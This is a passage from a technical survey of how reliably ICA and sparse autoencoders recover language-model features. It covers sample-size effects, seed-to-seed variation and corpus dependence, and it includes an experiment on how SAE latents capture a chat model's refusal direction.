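A search over many dimensions can produce such outliers even from Gaussian noise. Take n white Gaussian activations with d entries each, and choose the direction that points at one of them. That activation's value along the direction is its length, about √d, so it adds about d²/n to the average fourth power. The other values look Gaussian, so the excess kurtosis is roughly d²/n. For GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 entries, this is about 590 with 1,000 activations, 59 with 10,000 and 0.6 with a million. With 10,000 activations, noise can therefore yield a higher kurtosis than the 31 that Liu and Han measured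 for their video-game component.

The textbook demonstrates the effect with three heavy-tailed signals of 500 samples each, mixed into 500 channels with a little noise. ICA recovered the signals after the data were reduced to three dimensions. With 50 dimensions, the recovered signals were noisier, and with 400, ICA returned only components with a single spike.

*Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA* (Särelä and Vigário, 2003) describes a second type of false component, which has broad bumps instead of spikes. It occurs when slow variation dominates the data, and Särelä and Vigário argue that the strict ICA model cannot solve the problem. The textbook explains the problem in terms of effective sample size. If a signal stays constant over blocks of k samples, n samples provide only n/k separate observations. Text has similar blocks, since a topic often lasts for a whole document.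 Liu and Han's million activations came from 10,000 documents, so the effective sample size for topic features may be much closer to 10,000 than to a million.

A fit can converge and still contain false components. With activations scaled to length 1 and the strict stopping rule, Liu and Han obtained converged fits for 9 of GPT-2's 12 layers from 1,000 activations, but for only 8 from a million. The fits to the smaller sample also took fewer iterations. However, spikes are likely with a thousand points in 768 dimensions, so the easier convergence is no reason to trust those fits. Liu and Han also label individual components as stable or unstable, but the labels show only whether a component settled within one run, not whether it would recur on new data.

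Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, studied how many samples FastICA needs, using artificial d-dimensional data that are Gaussian in every direction except one. They proved that FastICA, starting from a random direction, needs on the order of d⁴ samples to find the non-Gaussian direction in its first step. The best efficient algorithms need about d². In simulations with d² samples, FastICA's estimate stayed about as far from the true direction as a random guess.

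For GPT-2 Small, d² is about 590,000 and d⁴ is about 350 billion, so a million activations lie between the two. For Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, even d² is 5.3 million. These growth rates omit constants, so they do not give exact minimum sample sizes. The artificial data may also be harder for FastICA than real activations. Ricci and colleagues found that FastICA succeeded on patches of photographs with about d² samples, which they attribute to images being strongly non-Gaussian. Language-model activations also have heavy tails, but the comparison gives little reason to trust every component of a full-size fit.

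Himberg and Hyvärinen's *Icasso* provides software for checking which components recur across new starting points and bootstrapped data. A bootstrap draws n samples with replacement from the original n. The software groups the components from all runs by the absolute correlation between their values. A reliable component forms a tight cluster with a member from nearly every run. A cluster's score is the average similarity among its members minus their average similarity to all other components, so an ideal cluster scores 1.

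Icasso was tested on magnetic recordings of brain activity with 17,730 samples, reduced from 122 channels to 20 dimensions. Over 15 runs from random starting points, 11 of the 20 clusters stood out as robust. These included known disturbances from eye movements, the heartbeat, biting and a digital watch. One of the most reliable clusters had no known explanation.

Rerunning ICA from new starting points does not test whether its directions would change with new samples. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) reports high average stability for ICA on text embeddings over eight random starts. This suggests that the algorithm rarely got stuck in different local optima, but a spike caused by one unusual token would recur from every start because the data still contain that token. A bootstrap sample omits any given token with a probability of only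 37 percent, so the spike could survive in most samples. Splitting the data into two separate halves, as Hyvärinen suggests in *ISCTEST* for his significance test, is stricter because the token can be in only one half. For text, it makes sense to split by document so that passages on one topic do not end up in both halves.

Resampling a single corpus cannot reveal that two features always occur together in it, or that a feature is never active in it, because every sample lacks the same kinds of examples.

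| What changed | What happens to the basis | Would more data of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Features combine differently | Axes turn, by 45 degrees in the four-point example | No |
| Two features always occur together in a fixed ratio | One combined direction replaces two | No, some inputs must contain one without the other |
| A feature never varies on D | Its direction is missing | No, unless it does vary on D and the sample missed it |
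| Two or more sources become Gaussian | Their plane stays, but the axes within it are arbitrary | No, but a corpus with other variance ratios would |
| Frequencies move towards a blind spot | The true directions stay, but the search may miss them | Yes near the blind spot; exactly at it, only another criterion helps |
| The sample becomes too small | False directions with high kurtosis appear | Yes, if the new samples are sufficiently independent |

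## Which features a dictionary of limited size keeps

A feature can be missing from a dictionary even when the data determine its direction and the sample is large enough to find it. An SAE has a fixed number of latents, and a language model may represent many more features. Training then leaves out some features, depending largely on how often each one occurs in the training data. An SAE trained on court rulings and one trained on Python code can therefore learn different latents even if the network has the same features, with the same directions, on both datasets.

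### Why frequency matters

Let zᵢ be the strength of feature i on a token, and let pᵢ be the share of tokens on which it is active. If the features' directions are perpendicular and no latent represents feature i, the reconstruction lacks its contribution on all of those tokens. This adds

pᵢ · E_D( zᵢ² | feature i is active )

to the mean squared error, so training favours the features for which this product is largest. If all features have similar strengths when they are active, frequency alone settles the order. Otherwise a rare but strong feature can outrank a common weak one. A feature with strength 3 on 1 percent of tokens adds as much error as a feature with strength 1 on 9 percent.

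In this hypothetical example, a network has six features, all of strength 1, and the SAE has room for three. The table shows the share of tokens on which each feature is active.

| Feature | Court rulings | Python code |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citation | 12% (kept) | 1% |
| Unclosed bracket | 8% (kept) | 20% (kept) |
| Number | 6% (kept) | 10% (kept) |
| Quoted text | 4% | 6% |
| Latin phrase | 2% | 0% |
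| Loop variable | 0% | 12% (kept) |

Both dictionaries contain the bracket and number features, so their shared-feature rate is 67 percent. Legal citations occur in the code, perhaps in comments, but too rarely for the code dictionary to include a latent for them. Quoted text occurs in both corpora, but neither dictionary has a latent for it. The shared-feature rate would be 50 percent if each dictionary had two latents and 75 percent if each had four. The rate therefore depends on dictionary size as well as on the network and the corpora.

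A small dictionary can also merge features. Suppose two perpendicular features of strength 1 are both active on 2 percent of tokens, and each is active alone on another 1 percent. If the dictionary has only one latent for them and it points along one feature, it misses the other on 3 percent of tokens, for an average squared error of 0.03. A latent halfway between them reconstructs the joint tokens exactly and has a squared error of 0.5 on tokens where only one feature is active, for an average of 0.01. Training therefore favours the mixture until a second latent is available.

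### A theory with more features than dimensions

Because mixtures can reduce the error, it isn't obvious that the latents of a small dictionary correspond to single features at all. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, work out conditions under which many of them do. They assume that the activation for every possible input x has the form

f(x) = A z(x).

This resembles the ICA model h = A s, but A has M columns, one for each feature, and M is larger than the number of dimensions d. The vector z(x) lists the strengths of the features, which are never negative. At most K of these strengths are above zero for any one input.

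A matrix with more columns than rows has no inverse, so sparsity has to make z(x) recoverable. Peng and colleagues require that

‖A v‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some constant γ > 0 and every vector v with at most 2K nonzero entries. Suppose two different lists of strengths, each with at most K nonzero entries, produced the same activation. Their difference would have at most 2K nonzero entries, and multiplying it by A would give zero, which the condition forbids.

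The uniqueness theorem compares A with any other dictionary that meets the same kind of condition and reproduces every activation exactly. If such a dictionary has M columns and at most K active entries per input, it must be A itself, up to the order of its columns. No such dictionary can work with fewer than K active entries per input. One with fewer than M columns, even if it drops only a single feature, needs at least 2K active entries for some inputs, twice A's limit.

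ICA's identifiability theorem requires the sources to be independent. The corresponding condition in the theorem here is richness, which means that for every set of K features, there must be inputs on which exactly those features are active, with sufficiently varied strengths. This condition is demanding; for example, a jazz feature that never occurs without a music feature violates it. This theorem also concerns exact reconstruction of all possible inputs, whereas a real SAE only approximates the activations on a particular input distribution D.

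### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues' second theorem, which they call the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximate. Sort the features by their frequency on D, and let T(m) be the total frequency of all features after the m-th. For any cosine similarity below 1 that one may demand, there is a constant C such that an SAE with m latents has a latent at least that similar to feature i whenever

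pᵢ ≥ C · T(m).

C depends on the required similarity and on the constants in the assumptions, but not on m or M. Thresholding the latent's activation also identifies, with few errors, when the feature is active. The SAE must allow K active latents per input, and its error must be within a constant factor of the lowest possible for its size.

The theorem also requires D to be regular. Whenever one feature is active, any other given feature must be absent with at least some fixed probability ρ. The corpus of English novels and French court rulings fails this test because its features for French and legal text are always active together. In addition, the strengths of the active features must spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 without clustering at particular values. This keeps the features comparable in strength, which is why the condition involves only their frequencies. For simplicity,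 the theorem assumes that every input has exactly K active features.

The proof first bounds the SAE's error. A dictionary of the m most frequent features omits only the less frequent ones, so its mean squared error is at most K · T(m). A well-trained SAE's error is at most a constant times that bound. If a feature's frequency is much larger than this error, the SAE must accurately reconstruct most of the inputs that contain the feature.

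When K is 2, the activations for inputs with only the bracket and the number active fill part of a plane, and rebuilding them accurately takes two latents that span nearly the same plane. The activations for inputs with a bracket and quoted text fill part of a second plane, which takes another pair of latents. The two planes meet in a line, the direction of the bracket, so the latent that belongs to both pairs must lie close to that line. This argument needs the regularity condition, which guarantees that the bracket also occurs without the number.

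The theorem implies that the dictionaries for two input distributions share at least the features that pass the threshold on both. The actual overlap can be much larger than this guaranteed minimum. In the six-feature example, T(3) is 6 percent for the rulings and 7 percent for the code. If we ignore the assumption that exactly K features are active, C = 1 would guarantee all the features marked as kept, while C = 2 would guarantee only the citation feature on the rulings and only the bracket feature on the code, so no shared feature.

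The theorem's guarantee is also weak at realistic dictionary sizes. If the frequency of the r-th feature is proportional to 1/r², the theorem guarantees on the order of √m features for a dictionary of m latents, or roughly 128 for a dictionary of 16,384. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs trained on simulated data recovered a much larger fraction, so the bound is probably loose. The theorem explains why frequent features should recur, but it doesn't predict how many will.

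Features in a hierarchy, such as music and jazz, violate the regularity condition too, and Peng and colleagues prove a separate result for them. A large enough dictionary has one latent that is active whenever music is and another that is active whenever jazz is. Their directions, however, are not unique. If jazz never occurs without music, then for any λ ≥ 0

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁),

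where a₁ is the direction for music and a₂ the direction for jazz. Both sides have the same number of active entries, on the same inputs. Two SAEs could therefore agree perfectly about when jazz is present and still have different directions for it, which a comparison by cosine similarity might count as a mismatch.

### The test on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, mainly for search: Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They used about 90 million vectors from 13 datasets, most of them questions and answers. They set aside one multilingual dataset and split the other 12 into two groups of six, once by separating the datasets built from Wikipedia from the rest and once at random. These four groups and the full collection made five training sets for each model. They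 trained an SAE on each set, with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active for any text, and counted one-to-one matches with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Between 26 and 59 percent of the SAE directions matched across pairs of training sets, compared with at most 15 percent of principal components, with a median of 1 percent. Discarding every match that had a competing candidate left the SAE range almost unchanged, at 25 to 57 percent. Matching the latents by their activations on the same texts instead of by direction gave 22 to 61 percent. The ambiguity of direction in hierarchies therefore doesn't seem to explain much of the mismatch.

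The theory predicts this contrast, since a change in feature frequencies alone can rotate principal components. But principal components are a weak baseline. Those with nearly equal variances can rotate a long way after a small change in the data, so their failure to match is a poor measure of how different two training sets are. Also, eight of the ten pairs of training sets for each model have at least one dataset in common, and the highest shared-feature rates may come from pairs that share much of their text.

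Even the random division changes the content, because it assigns whole datasets to one side or the other. The PAQ and FEVER datasets supply 83 percent of the vectors on one side, and HotpotQA and MS MARCO supply 80 percent on the other. The random division therefore can't show how much agreement is lost when only the sample changes. Measuring that would require assigning individual texts at random.

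A better comparison is a control in which Peng and colleagues retrained three of the Gemini SAEs on the full collection from a different random seed. The share of matching directions was 91.8 percent with 512 latents, 87.0 percent with 4,096 and 54.5 percent with 32,768. They ran no such control with 16,384 latents, but if the rate falls steadily with size, it should lie between the last two values. A rate of 26 percent would then be well below the rate after a change of seed, but 59 percent might not be.

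To test the role of frequency directly, they also measured how often each latent was strongly active on its own training set and on the other one, and took the smaller value. In random pairs of one latent with a match in the other dictionary and one without, the matched latent had the higher value 84 to 93 percent of the time. This fits the prediction that dictionaries share the features that are frequent in both corpora, though rare latents might also be harder to reproduce on any data.

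Comparisons between sizes support the idea that larger dictionaries add to smaller ones. With 4,096 latents, 72.6 percent of the Gemini directions and 69.4 percent of the Nemotron directions had a match in all five larger SAEs. With 512 latents, the figures were only 59.2 and 50.6 percent, even though the smallest dictionary should hold the most frequent features. This may be because some of its latents mix several features.

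For example, in a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent responded to words beginning with "a" and was active on 88 to 100 percent of the words in each of four groups, which began with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent was still active on all the "ah" words but on only 24 to 39 percent of the words in each of the other three groups, which now had their own latents. With 131,072 latents, a general "a" latent reappeared alongside the specific ones and was active on 93 to 100 percent of the words in each group.

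Peng and colleagues explain the dip at intermediate sizes by the number of latents available for a family of features. With one latent for the whole family, training mixes the general feature with the specific ones. With a few more, each latent combines the general feature with one specific feature, and no latent covers the whole family. With enough latents, each feature gets its own. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents per text as the largest one. The features a dictionary contains therefore depend on the number of active latents as well as on its total size.

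### How much changes with the seed alone

The effect of the data is hard to measure because SAEs differ so much between training runs on the same data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. In an SAE with 131,000 latents on a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features recurred across seeds. They found similar disagreement in several layers of three language models and on two datasets. SAEs with an ℓ₁ penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of active latents for each input. They conclude that an SAE decomposes activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses.

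The 30 percent figure doesn't hold in other settings. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates that vary widely between models and layers. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and trained on a billion tokens. They presented the activations in the same order in every run, so the runs differed only in their initial weights. On average, about 75 percent of the latents in one run had a match in another.

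Individual latents varied widely around this average. About 52 percent recurred in at least 95 percent of the other runs, while about 10 percent recurred in at most 5 percent of them. The unstable latents were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, and the stable ones on 0.44 percent. The unstable latents also responded more often to surface patterns, with automatic descriptions mentioning substrings for 38.9 percent of them and 11.3 percent of the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents harmed the reconstruction far less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their lower frequency.

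Longer training reduced the instability, but the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. An ℓ₁ penalty nearly eliminated unstable latents, leaving 0.3 percent in one configuration, though that SAE explained 83 percent of the variance instead of 89 percent.

Individual unstable latents rarely recur across runs, but together they occupy a similar region in every run. Their effective dimension is 59 to 65 percent of the dimension of the activation space, compared with about 80 percent for the stable latents. The main directions of the unstable set in one run also describe the unstable sets of other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs find different axes within a shared subspace, much as ICA returns arbitrary axes in a plane where the activations are Gaussian.

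Gerasimov and colleagues checked that this mechanism can produce the pattern by building artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had directions spread over the whole space, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but latents for the other 20 recurred only about 25 percent of the time. The experiment shows that crowding into a plane is enough to cause instability. In GPT-2, however, the shared region is more than half of the space, a much looser constraint than a plane, and they do not claim that every unstable latent has this cause.

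The amount of training data also matters. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small random samples of activations with an SAE trained on 500 million tokens from the same text source. They counted a latent as shared only if its direction and the weights that detect it both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same latent in the large SAE. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the shared-feature rate was 2 percent with 5 million tokens, 17 percent with 25 million and 29 percent with 50 million. Reconstruction quality came close to that of the large SAE much earlier, so good reconstruction does not show that the latents have settled.

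Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a random sample and the full data lead to the same dictionary as both grow, if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. The instability between seeds suggests that at least one of these conditions often fails in practice. The theorem covers only random samples. When Ghosh and colleagues instead chose activations far apart from one another, the average length of the training vectors for Gemma 2 2B rose by 19 to 29 percent. The rule for choosing activations can therefore change the input distribution, including its frequencies, even if the text stays the same.

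A forum post, *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, measures the effects of both the seed and the corpus in one network, GPT-2 Small. With 12,288 latents in layer 8, about 55 percent matched when only the seed changed. When only the corpus changed, between 6 and 29 percent matched. The highest rate was for two broad web collections, the Pile and RedPajama, and the lowest was for RedPajama and TinyStories, a synthetic collection of simple children's stories.

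| What differed | Setting | Shared-feature rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents | 30% | Paulo and Belrose |
| Seed | GPT-2, 16,384 latents | 75% on average | Gerasimov and colleagues |
| Seed | Gemini embeddings, 4,096 and 32,768 latents | 87% and 54.5% | Peng and colleagues |
| Seed | GPT-2 Small, 12,288 latents | 55–56% | *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* |
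| Amount of data, 50 or 500 million tokens | Gemma 2 2B | 29% | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Training set | Two embedding models, 16,384 latents | 26–59% | Peng and colleagues |
| Corpus | GPT-2 Small, 12,288 latents | 6–29% | *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* |

The two GPT-2 Small rows are the best evidence in the table that the corpus matters beyond the randomness of training. They come from one small model, and the matching was not one-to-one, which inflates all the rates somewhat, but the difference between 55 percent and 29 percent or less is still large. Otherwise, rates from different rows are harder to compare because the networks, sizes, amounts of training and matching rules differ.

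### Refusal on web text and on chat

An early experiment, from 2024, shows how selecting features by frequency can affect whether a dictionary captures a particular concept. Chat models refuse many harmful requests, and earlier work had linked this behaviour to a single direction in their activations. This refusal direction is the average activation at the end of harmful instructions minus the average at the end of harmless ones. Computing it doesn't require an SAE, so it can be used to check independently whether an SAE has captured the concept.

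The experimenters trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. One was trained on the Pile, which is mostly web text and other documents, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Both datasets were in the model's chat format and the training settings were identical, so neither format nor settings can explain the difference between the SAEs.

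They then tried to rebuild the refusal direction from a few latents of each SAE. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation differed between harmful and harmless instructions, then found the weighted sum of the top k latents' directions that was closest to the refusal direction. It took more than 32 latents of the web-text SAE to get closer to the refusal direction than a single latent of the chat SAE.

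The latents also differed in meaning. The two highest-ranked chat latents for harmful requests responded at the end of such requests, just before a refusal. The corresponding web-text latents responded to the ends of assistant replies and to line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The web-text latent closest to the refusal direction seemed to represent references to harm in general and often responded to the harmful words themselves. The best chat latent was more effective than this one at changing whether the model refused.

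This may be because harmful instructions are rare in the Pile, while text that mentions harm is common. In a dictionary of about 33,000 latents, a general latent for harm reduces the error on web text more than a specific latent for harmful requests does. The specific latent is more useful on chat data.

Two further SAEs, trained on the same two corpora but using the base model (Qwen before chat training), separated the effect of the data from the effect of the model. The base-model SAE trained on chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile. The choice of data thus mattered more than whether the activations came from the base or the chat model.

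The experiment used only one SAE for each combination of model and corpus, so it has no baseline for how much results vary between random seeds. But the advantage of chat data appeared with activations from both models, so it is less likely to be an accident of initialisation. The result also concerns only one concept, so it can't show how many other latents changed.

### Training on the model's own text

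Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, trained SAEs on text that each language model generated itself, instead of on an outside corpus. They gave each model only the marker that begins a text and let it continue freely, which yielded about 100 million tokens for most models. The input distribution then depends on the model's weights and the sampling procedure. They hypothesized that unfamiliar text makes SAEs unstable, so SAEs trained on the model's own text should agree better across seeds.

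The first comparison was between each model's own text and instruction data, using Pythia models that had no instruction training. On Pythia 2.8B, the shared-feature rate between two seeds was 0.29 for the model's own text, 0.22 for the instruction datasets Alpaca and OpenInstruct, and 0.13 for the instruction dataset FLAN. On Pythia 1.4B, the rate was 0.61 for FLAN and 0.71 for the other three. Text from the other Pythia model also gave lower rates than a model's own text, 0.23 instead of 0.29 on Pythia 2.8B and 0.69 instead of 0.71 on Pythia 1.4B.

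In GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2B and three Llama models, SAEs trained on web text from the Pile had a slightly higher shared-feature rate than those trained on the model's own text. SAEs trained on FineWeb, another web collection, also had a higher rate than those trained on the model's own text in four of the five models. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is diverse enough to cover what these models can do, and that larger samples of generated text might help.

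These rates all compare two seeds on one corpus, so they measure how reproducible the dictionaries are, not how similar dictionaries from different corpora would be. With two seeds per setting, small differences such as that between 0.7145 and 0.7138 are not meaningful. The FLAN result is more substantial, and it complicates comparisons between corpora. If one corpus produces less stable dictionaries than another, part of the mismatch between their dictionaries comes from that instability, and a seed baseline from the more stable corpus would underestimate that part.

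### Different selections or different features

A low shared-feature rate has at least two possible explanations. The network may have one large set of features, and each dictionary may keep only those that are frequent in its training data. Or the directions may differ between corpora, for example because features combine differently, as in the four-point example, where the sparse axes turn by 45 degrees. Counting matches can't distinguish these explanations, because a latent goes unmatched whether its feature is missing from the other dictionary or its direction has turned.

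The refusal experiment favours selection. The refusal direction was present in Qwen's activations whichever corpus the SAE was trained on, and the web-text SAE only lacked a separate latent for it. However, the direction itself was computed by averaging over chosen harmful and harmless instructions. It shows that the network separates these two groups of prompts, but doesn't establish whether the direction belongs to a fixed list of features.

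Peng and colleagues found that matched latents tend to be frequent in both corpora. This also fits selection, but the seed studies make it weaker evidence, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents are rarer even when the data stay the same. Frequent latents would therefore be somewhat more likely to match even if the corpora did not select different features. A sharper test would compare latents that are equally frequent in their own training set and check whether those that are rare in the other corpus are more likely to lack a match there.

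Selection by frequency can't explain the differences between seeds, because the features' frequencies are the same for every seed. But near the limit of a dictionary's size, many features may be almost equally frequent. If frequency falls off as 1/r², where r is a feature's rank, the features ranked 16,384 and 16,385 differ in frequency by about 0.01 percent. Exchanging them hardly changes the error, so the initial weights can determine which one gets a latent. The features kept still come from one set, but the selection is partly random. The shared subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found suggest that the rare latents may instead be arbitrary axes with no individual counterparts in the network.

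If the network has one set of features, a latent missing from a small dictionary trained on code should appear in a larger one, provided that the feature occurs in the code often enough and apart from the features that usually accompany it. If the latents are arbitrary axes, enlarging the dictionaries need not make them agree. Peng and colleagues found that many directions persist in larger dictionaries trained on the same data, which supports the first prediction for frequent features. But their seed control and the GPT-2 Small comparison both show a lower shared-feature rate in larger dictionaries, so the added latents are less reproducible than those already there. Selection from a common set therefore better explains the features that are frequent in at least one of the corpora, but the evidence doesn't show that such a set exists for the rarest latents.

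## What happens when a fitted dictionary is applied to new data

Researchers often train a dictionary once and then apply it to whatever text they want to study. Its directions stay the same because neither the network nor the dictionary changes. But on new text, a given latent may respond to different inputs, different latents may be active together, and the dictionary may describe the network's activations less accurately.

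### Labels that change with the corpus

To label a direction, researchers usually collect the inputs with the highest values along it and look for what they have in common, so the label depends on the corpus as well as the direction. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can be misleading for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Annotators looked at the sentences from four datasets that most strongly activated a given neuron (a single entry of the activation). Within one dataset, the sentences often seemed to express one simple concept, but in another dataset the same neuron seemed to express a different one. The annotators found about 2.5 patterns per neuron on average. The same thing happened with linear combinations of neurons.

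Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons why the sentences that lie farthest along a direction in one corpus may share a theme even if the direction has no single meaning. Common corpora cover only narrow subsets of possible English sentences, and BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together. They distinguish concepts that correspond to a direction across all text from those that correspond to it only within one dataset or one small region of the activation space.

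Suppose, for example, that a direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature for song titles and 0.5 with a feature for dates, and that both features have strength 10 when active. Song titles then score 6 and dates score 5. In music reviews, the highest-scoring sentences all contain song titles, while in history articles without song titles, they all contain dates. If the two corpora were pooled, song titles would fill the top of the list, and the response to dates would be visible only at lower values.

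The illusion concerns the label, since BERT's response to each sentence was the same throughout. Nor does the illusion show that SAE latents mix concepts, because nobody had selected the neurons for sparsity. But researchers label latents in much the same way, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports several labels that fail. One latent had a 0.989 probability of being more active on a random text about Italy than on a random other text, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another latent responded to "living room" in English but not to the French translation, so a label naming only the concept would be too broad.

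Simplified descriptions of a network can fail on new inputs even when they have no verbal labels. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained transformers on controlled tasks, such as balancing parentheses and completing code. They then simplified the models' internal representations by clustering them or reducing their dimension. The simplified models matched the originals better on familiar inputs than on inputs that required systematic generalisation. In some cases the simplified version failed to generalise where the original succeeded, and in others it generalised better. The originals' weights did not change between the tests, so these mismatches come from the simplification and don't show that the network switched to other features.

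### What an optimal dictionary must satisfy

A mismatch between a dictionary and new data can also appear in how the latents activate together. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that every dictionary must meet at a local minimum of its training objective. Roughly, when one latent is off, the others must still take a wide range of values.

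For two latents, let c₁ and c₂ be their activations on a token and θ the angle between their directions w₁ and w₂. Provided that both latents are off on at least one token, the condition is

1 − cos θ ≤ m / E_D(c₂),

where m is the largest value that c₂ takes while c₁ = 0. The same must hold with the latents exchanged.

In a plot with c₁ on the horizontal axis, c₂ on the vertical axis and a point for each token, the tokens on which the first latent is off lie on the vertical axis. If the latents are independent, these points reach the maximum value of c₂. If the second latent is active only when the first is, as might happen if the first is for dogs and the second for labradors, the only point on the vertical axis is the origin. Then m is zero, and the condition fails unless both latents have exactly the same direction.

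The condition follows from how the sparsity penalty changes when the second direction is tilted slightly towards the first, from w₂ to w₂ + εw₁. The second latent then contributes some of what the first one did, so c₁ can fall by εc₂ without changing the reconstruction. This lowers the penalty by εE_D(c₂). However, the tilted vector has length 1 + ε cos θ to first order, and scaling it back to length 1 increases c₂, which raises the penalty by ε cos θ E_D(c₂).

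Activations cannot be negative, so this trade runs into trouble on tokens where only the second latent is active. There c₁ is already zero and cannot fall. The remedy is to raise c₁ by εm on every token and subtract the constant vector εm w₁ through the bias, a fixed offset in the reconstruction. In total, the average penalty changes by

ε( m − (1 − cos θ) E_D(c₂) ),

before multiplying by the strength of the penalty. If this is negative, the tilt improves the dictionary, so the original was not optimal.

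Suppose the directions are perpendicular and the second latent has strength 1 on 10 percent of tokens. The left side of the condition is then 1. If the second latent is ever active alone, the right side is 1/0.1 = 10 and the pair passes. If it is never active alone, the right side is 0 and the pair fails.

An SAE can avoid such hierarchies by making the latents mutually exclusive. As with the features for French and legal text, one latent for the combined direction incurs a smaller penalty than two separate ones. The labrador latent can therefore cover the dog feature too, and the dog latent can stay off for labradors. Dorrell uses this to explain why a latent for words starting with "s" may not activate on the word "short". The network may still represent "short" as a word starting with "s", so the latent's failure to activate is not evidence about how the network organises these concepts.

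This seems to conflict with Peng and colleagues' result that a large dictionary can have one latent for all music and another for jazz, but the objectives differ. Peng and colleagues limit the number of active latents, which the tilt does not reduce, while Dorrell's condition concerns a penalty on the sum of the latents' activations, which the tilt does reduce.

### Foreign words and indented code

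Dorrell tested the condition on a public SAE with 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The SAE was trained on OpenWebText, a collection of mostly English web pages. Each test used about 65,000 tokens from one dataset. On OpenWebText, about 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5 percent of tokens, and none of the about 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 percent increased the number of pairs to 77 million, and none of those violated it either.

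English Wikipedia also produced no violating pairs, but French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and computer code did. In the French case, one latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "Le Monde Diplomatique" or "résumé", and the other is a grammar latent that responds to "as" and "like". In English web text, the grammar latent is often active when the foreign-word latent is not. On French Wikipedia, the foreign-word latent is active on so many tokens that it is active whenever the grammar latent is.

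One grammar latent from these tests was far from violating the condition on the training data. It was active on 2,129 of about 130,000 OpenWebText tokens, and the foreign-word latent was off on 2,115 of those. If the grammar latent's activations all have similar strength, the right side of the condition is about 130,000/2,129, or 61, while the left side can never exceed 2. When the grammar latent is active only on tokens where the foreign-word latent is also active, the right side drops to 0 and the pair violates the condition.

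Training on French text would therefore change at least one of the two latents. Tilting the grammar direction slightly towards the foreign-word direction would reduce the penalty without harming the reconstruction. The violation shows that this dictionary is not optimal for French, but not that GPT-2 represents French differently from the French phrases in English pages. GPT-2 may use the same foreign-word direction for both, and the only differences may be how often it occurs and which other features occur with it.

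A latent that responds to stray spaces in prose is active throughout the indentation in Python code. A second latent is active only within nested indentation, so on code it is active only together with the first. In OpenWebText, the second latent responds to islands and beaches, such as "Sapelo Island", and is never active with the first. Someone who labelled it from web text would call it an island latent, much as annotators of BERT named different concepts on different corpora. The SAE's encoder, which computes how active each latent is, may also respond wrongly to unfamiliar activations from GPT-2, so the example does not prove that GPT-2 itself treats islands and indentation alike.

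The condition extends from pairs to larger sets of latents. Dorrell took the 25 latents closest to violating the pairwise condition and compared each with up to 100 others at once. No set failed on OpenWebText, English Wikipedia or the Pile. Sets came closer to failing on French and German, but none did. On general code, 2 of the 25 latents failed, and on Python, 3 did. A related condition on the reconstruction error, which is what the dictionary leaves out, held on French and German Wikipedia but not on code. A few latents were too closely aligned with a pattern in the code's reconstruction error that ran from indentation to fragments of variable names.

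As a check, Dorrell also kept the text fixed and applied the layer-8 SAE to other layers:

| Layer | Share of variance unexplained | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 146 |
| 6 | 47% | 22 |
| 7 | 30% | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 14% | 0 |
| 9 | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 138% | 3 |

The test can detect a change in the activations even when the text stays the same, but it is not very sensitive. At layer 7, the SAE left twice as much variance unexplained as at its own layer, but no pair failed. At layer 10, it reconstructed the activations less accurately than a constant guess would, yet only three pairs failed. A pair can pass because of a single token on which the second latent is strongly active without the first. The clean result on English Wikipedia therefore rules out strict hierarchies among the common latents, but it does not show whether an SAE trained on that text would learn the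 same directions.

### Following the directions of greatest variance

Another way to measure a mismatch is to compare the dictionary with the directions in which the new activations are largest. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the starting point is the second-moment matrix

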